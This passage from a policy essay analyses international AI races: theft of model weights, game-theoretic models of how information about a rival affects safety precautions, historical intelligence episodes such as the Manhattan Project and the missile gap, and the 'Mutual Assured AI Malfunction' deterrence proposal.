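A leading government might accept that exchange if it mainly fears powerful AI in anyone's hands, but would not if it mainly fears falling behind. *America's Superintelligence Project* addresses part of this concern, warning that the stakes are too high to leave security as it is.

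Both arguments support better security, but they lead to different conclusions about what to do until it exists, which could take a long time. If level 5 takes five years and the lead is eight months, requiring security first would postpone caution until well after the period in which most advocates of a pause think it is needed. The rule makes more sense if a few inexpensive measures would stop most thefts. In the example, limiting a rival to stealing one model instead of every model would restore most of the lead within a year, even though security would still be far from perfect.

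### Better models and better armies

The Cipher Brief calls the American lead in AI models "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint", because armed forces take years to absorb new AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official who works at the security company Binary Defense, told the site that once models are "good enough", the advantage moves to the side that deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to its command systems. He thinks most Pentagon projects stall after the prototype stage, before they become tools that soldiers trust.

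If Estes is right, a general who steals an American model gains little over one who downloads a Chinese model from a few months earlier. The Chinese army is already using DeepSeek's models to modernise its medical services, according to research by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies that The Cipher Brief cites. Estes's argument also weakens the case against restraint, since a leading country that gave up a few months of model quality would lose little on the battlefield as long as its army kept learning to use the models it had.

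The Pentagon's seven-month replacement of Claude fits this view, because changing habits took much longer than signing contracts. The idea that China is better at adoption has less support. The Cipher Brief points to China's power to bring civilian companies into military work, but outsiders know little about how well Chinese units use AI. It also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which ranks the United States 24th for AI adoption, at 28 per cent, but that figure covers civilian use and is weak evidence of how well either army has adopted AI.

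Hacking is the main exception, because a small team can use a model that finds security flaws without retraining an army or rebuilding its equipment. Nickel and Miller write that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber have both shown a remarkable ability to find weaknesses in software and launch attacks. A few months' lead in such models gives defenders time to repair their systems first, but a theft could end that lead in a day.

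## Does knowing a rival's progress calm a race or drive it?

Stealing the weights of a rival's model narrows the capability gap. Intelligence about how well the model performs does not, but it may change what the spy's government does next. A government that thinks its rival is equally advanced may skip tests to get ahead, while one that learns it has a year's lead can take more care.

The same access often lets a state both track a rival's progress and copy its work, since a hacker who can read a laboratory's test results may also be able to copy its code. Copying helps the laggard at the leader's expense, while knowledge of a rival's progress can make both sides safer or put both in more danger. States also need this knowledge to enforce any agreement, which holds only if they can detect cheating soon enough.

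### A race with and without secrets

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known argument that knowing a rival's progress is dangerous. In its model, teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

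Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.6. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. Winning that way is worth just under 0.2 to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.2, so the laggard gains nothing by overtaking. In general, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the laggard a reason to overtake is its lead divided by enmity. If the lead shrinks to 0.15, the leader's safety level falls to 0.25, and the chance of a disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

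A team that knows only its own capability takes precautions if it is strong, because it will probably win anyway, and gambles if it is weak. A disaster is then likely only when the winner is weak, which means that both teams are weak. If μ is 4, the chance that both capabilities are below 1 is one in 16. A race between well-informed teams is dangerous when their capabilities are within 1 of each other, and the chance of that is seven in 16.

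For two teams, the formulas give these chances of a disaster:

| Enmity | Highest possible capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Armstrong and his co-authors call this "the curse of too much information". The fourth row is an exception, because when enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know about each other are safer than teams that know only about themselves. Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. They argue that AI developers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

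### When small leads decide the race

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, so even a tiny lead is decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. State i has capability xᵢ and chooses safety sᵢ, the probability that the technology works without a disaster if that state wins. Its performance is kᵢ = xᵢ − sᵢ. Its chance of beating state j is:

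Pᵢ = exp(m × kᵢ) / [exp(m × kᵢ) + exp(m × kⱼ)]

Here exp(z) means 2.718 raised to the power z, and m is decisiveness, or how much a lead in performance counts. With a performance lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 88 per cent of the time if it is 10. Its average payoff is:

Uᵢ = sᵢ × Pᵢ + (1 − e) × sⱼ × Pⱼ

The first term is the chance that the state wins safely. The second is the chance that its rival does, marked down for enmity.

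If decisiveness is 1 and enmity is 0.9, both states take full precautions whatever the gap, because cutting corners gains them so little. If decisiveness is 10, the result depends heavily on the gap. Solving the two formulas for states that know each other's capabilities gives:

| Leader's advantage in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 22% | 78% |
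| 0.5 | 53% | 18% | 53% |
| 1 | 99% | 21% | 9% |

Learning a rival's progress therefore leads states to compete less if they are far apart, but to cut corners on safety if they are level. Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that the calming effect is stronger except when decisiveness is high, so a race is usually safer when capabilities are public than when they are private. In their main example, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous once decisiveness passes about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.2 wins 77 per cent of the time. Even above that level, the added danger can be small. If the better performer always wins, the chance of disaster in the same example is 49 per cent whether capabilities are public or private.

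Roussel and colleagues still repeat the older result that knowing too much about a rival's progress is a hazard, without mentioning that this depends on how decisive a lead is. In drones, a lead is probably not very decisive, because an army that falls behind can catch up the next year. Openness should therefore help, though not much if both sides are already careful. In a race to superintelligence, a lead might be decisive enough for the hazard to appear.

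Nobody has measured decisiveness for any kind of military AI, and it can change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness rises as scientists become surer of what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort might have achieved nothing. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and American spending rose sharply.

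The model also separates the effects of stealing a rival's technology from those of learning about its progress. If both states already know the gap between them, a theft that cuts it from 0.5 to zero raises the chance of disaster from 53 to 78 per cent, while a report that only confirms the gap leaves that chance unchanged. Theft would do less harm if the thief also learned how to use the technology safely, a possibility that Stafford's model allows for.

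### What better intelligence does to a budget

Governments also use intelligence to decide how many weapons to buy. Pecht and Tishler (2012), in *The Value of Military Intelligence*, model two countries that divide their budgets between civilian spending, weapons and intelligence. Each plans against a rival somewhat stronger than the real one, to be on the safe side:

Strength planned against = true strength × [1 + c × q / (q + k)]

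In this formula, c is the planners' caution, k is spending on intelligence, and q is the amount of spending that halves the safety margin. If the rival has 100 missiles and c is 0.5, a country that spends nothing on intelligence plans against 150 missiles. If it spends q, it plans against 125.

When intelligence only improves this estimate, neither country's best choice depends on the other's, and there is no arms race. But intelligence can also make a country's weapons more effective, for example by locating targets, and an advantage in intelligence may help deter the rival. With these benefits included, a country whose intelligence improves buys fewer weapons and spends more on civilians, while its rival has to spend more on intelligence to keep up. Pecht and Tishler call this a "knowledge race", and it leaves the country with weaker intelligence worse off.

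Pecht and Tishler applied their model to Israel and Syria from 1996 to 2009. Their estimates imply that, without intelligence, Israel would plan against a Syrian force 22 per cent stronger than the real one, and Syria against an Israeli force 53 per cent stronger. Spending a billion dollars on intelligence would reduce Israel's margin to about 4 per cent and Syria's only to about 47. These numbers are little more than illustrations, because Syria published no figures for its intelligence spending and they had to assume that it took 4 to 7 per cent of the defence budget.

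The model suggests why a rival might welcome one kind of spying and fear another. A satellite picture that shows a country has only ten missiles may persuade its enemy to build fewer, but it also shows the enemy where to aim.

### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project began as a race against a German bomb that was never close to completion. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the project's work in Chicago, warned that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence to support this, as Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* Compton assumed that German physicists knew as much as he did. The assumption was reasonable, and it helped him argue for a bigger American project. At about the same time, the Germans, who did understand the physics, were deciding that a bomb would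 take too long to build during the war.

Better information arrived slowly. By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a source in a German scientific publishing house, had concluded that the Germans were making no real progress toward a bomb. It could track the physicist Werner Heisenberg too easily, and it saw no sign of the huge factories a bomb would need. General Groves, who ran the American project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic weapon was unlikely, but wrote that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". That November, an American scientific mission following the troops into Europe found documents and laboratories showing that Germany had no bomb. Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until the spring of 1945.

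His caution had some logic. Suppose an unnecessary bomb project is a loss of 1, and facing a German bomb without having one is a loss of 100. Carrying on then makes sense as long as the chance of a German bomb is above 1 per cent. Even very good intelligence that lowered the estimate from 50 to 5 per cent would not change the decision.

But fear of Germany doesn't explain why the project continued after Germany was out of the race. By mid-1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson was describing that race to members of Congress in the past tense. The project now had another purpose, the war with Japan, and considerable momentum. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos when it became clear there was no German bomb to deter. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act in 1939, said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

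Emery-Xu and his co-authors cite the Manhattan Project as a case in which uncertainty about a rival led a government to put speed ahead of safety. They point to the first nuclear test, which went ahead although the physicist Edward Teller had once feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The example is weak because Teller's colleagues had calculated that this was extremely improbable, and because the test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The project is better evidence that not knowing a rival's progress can start a race than that finding out can stop one.

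### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the United States again raced against a rival that was behind. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force estimated that the Soviets might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

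American reconnaissance satellites began to return film that August. They photographed far more of the Soviet Union than spy planes had, but analysts still did not find the missile bases they were looking for. In June 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. In September it reduced the estimate to between 10 and 25. According to Emery-Xu and his co-authors, the Soviets actually had about four missiles, while the United States had 40.

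One explanation for the American build-up is Soviet secrecy. Khrushchev claimed a lead he didn't have, hoping that the United States would give way if it thought it was far behind. He could not prove the lead, and his claims frightened the Americans into building faster. This explanation fits the years up to 1961 but not what came next, because the United States knew by then that it was ahead and still went on to deploy more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. Robert McNamara said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans. Satellites showed what the Soviets had already built, but not what they would build in the next five years.

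The same information that reassured Washington alarmed Moscow. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced publicly that the United States was well ahead, and Khrushchev learned that his bluff had failed. The following year he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba. He wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, but many historians think he also wanted a quick way to make up for his shortage of long-range missiles. Sending the missiles was a gamble, whereas in the models a laggard becomes more careful when it learns that it is far behind and that its rival knows this.

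Sputnik fits the theory better. American officials hurried their own satellite programme once a rival they had underestimated was openly ahead. A rushed attempt failed in December 1957, and they succeeded in January 1958.

### Silence and deception

Secrecy can also alert a rival to a weapons programme. During the Second World War, the editors of *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, held back papers that might help Germany build an atomic bomb and published them only in 1946 (APS News, 2024). In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, looked through recent foreign journals and found nothing about nuclear fission, one of the most exciting subjects in physics two years earlier. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, according to Physics Today's *Stalin,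 Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*.

Flerov learned only that a rival thought a bomb worth building, not how to build one. His letter probably added to the case for a Soviet programme without deciding it, though its influence is hard to judge. Soviet spies had been reporting on the British and American work since 1941, and Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies* attributes the Kremlin's new interest in nuclear physics to those reports. According to the science news site Scientific Russia, the army released Flerov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed what he suspected.

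The same silence would be less revealing in AI. Flerov could draw a conclusion because physicists normally published their results. AI companies have long kept many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so a missing paper is no sign of a military project.

Deliberate deception is riskier still. From 1959 the FBI used an American army sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, as a double agent against Soviet military intelligence. In the 1960s he passed on genuine documents mixed with false claims about a nerve gas that American chemists had tried and failed to make usable, so that Soviet chemists would waste years on it. The journalist David Wise, who revealed the operation in 2000, raised the possibility that it had instead spurred them to develop better gases. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, wrote that year about a similar deception that suggested to Moscow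 that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme.

It is disputed whether either deception enlarged the Soviet programmes. The evidence for a link is mostly timing and later recollection, and Soviet biologists had their own reasons to want military money. But a government that pretends to be racing also risks losing credit for its restraint. If the Soviets believed the story about biological weapons, it would have undone much of any reassurance they took from President Nixon's renunciation of such weapons in 1969.

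### What outsiders can see of AI

Analysts can count chips and photograph data centres, but they know much less about unreleased models and how they are trained. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much as hardware. Its main example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025 because it needed far less computing power than they expected.

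Physical weapons are easier to measure than AI. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missile but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that no comparable test exists for AI. Researchers are trying to predict what a model will do by studying its internal workings, but their methods are not yet reliable enough to convince everyone.

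Poor measurement can lead a country to underestimate a rival or to overestimate it. American officials underestimated DeepSeek, and they may overestimate the Chinese government's ambitions. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI that matches people at most mental tasks. If China is not racing to superintelligence, as Rendall and colleagues suspect, the recommendation resembles Compton's memo of 1942. As in Compton's case, some of the people who warn most loudly about the rival would also benefit from a larger programme at home. But Groves's problem applies here too, because outsiders might be unable to tell a secret project from no project.

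Rendall and his co-authors add that two countries that measure AI differently could each believe it was the stronger and go to war expecting to win. An unnoticed cyberattack could make this worse, since the victim would enter a crisis counting on systems that no longer worked.

### Deterrence by sabotage

One proposal for preventing a race to superintelligence depends on states having good intelligence about their rivals' AI projects. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a system they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would wreck the project, starting with covert sabotage and escalating to open cyberattacks or even missile strikes on data centres. Because each state would expect this, none would try. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that powerful states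 would probably threaten sabotage in any case, so it is better to make the threats predictable.

The name imitates the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but the logic differs because a nuclear attacker has to fear retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates when a nuclear attack would still be worthwhile. Leaving aside the cost of the attack, an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal should strike only if victory is worth more than a ninth of the damage that retaliation would do. At 50 per cent, victory has to be worth more than all of it. In the paper's model of an AI race, the winner dominates completely and the loser cannot retaliate, so the prospect of a worse disaster deters nobody. Sabotage could deter a state only if it came before the race was over, and the saboteur would have to know when that was.

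Suppose a rival makes a real bid for dominance in 10 years out of 100. If intelligence agencies detect 80 per cent of real bids and raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other years, they will raise eight correct alarms and nine false ones. A state that attacked after every alarm would therefore hit projects that were not bids for dominance more often than projects that were, and would still miss two real bids.

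False alarms weaken deterrence as well as causing needless attacks. Suppose a state faces an 80 per cent chance of sabotage if it bids for AI dominance and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. Holding back protects it. If the figures were 40 and 30 per cent, holding back would hardly make it safer, and it might as well race. Fast progress also makes deterrence harder. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, an institute that wants a halt to superintelligence research, points out that deterrence by sabotage assumes a stage at which rivals can both see the danger and still stop it.

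The scheme also conflicts with the advice to protect AI laboratories from theft. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for governments to watch and sabotage each other's projects. That access would also let governments steal from the projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if laboratories became very secure, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. States that feared sabotage would also have a new reason to deceive their rivals, by trying to look further behind than they were. Khrushchev did the opposite when he exaggerated his missile force to win concessions.

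The largest omission from the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu is preventive attack. States in those models can choose only how carefully to develop their own technology. The Emery-Xu paper acknowledges that a state may attack to keep its rival from becoming too powerful, but sets this danger aside to study accidents. The omission matters most when a laggard learns it is far behind, which is where the models are most optimistic. They assume the laggard accepts defeat, so the leader can take its time. A real government that expected permanent domination might instead use force while it still could.

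The leader in a race may also be tempted to attack first. In September 1961, as the missile gap disappeared and the superpowers confronted each other over Berlin, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen worked out how a small surprise attack might destroy the Soviet nuclear force on the ground. Kennedy did not order it. According to an essay in Engelsberg Ideas, Israel attacked first in 1967 partly because it had excellent intelligence on Arab armies. The essay also notes that the United States and China have hacked each other for decades without a military crisis, and argues that spying is dangerous mainly when relations are already bad.

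Rendall and his co-authors see reasons to doubt that AI would lead to preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, strikes might not destroy a programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. They think the danger would rise sharply if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, which good intelligence would reveal.

Spying can still help both sides when one is able to stop the other's weapons program. Pecht and Tishler cite a 2008 model by Biran and Tauman in which one country tries to get nuclear weapons and the other spies on it to stop it. In the model, both countries do better with the spying than without it, and better still if it is more accurate, as long as both know how accurate it is. Neither the United States nor China is likely to tell the other how accurate its spying is.
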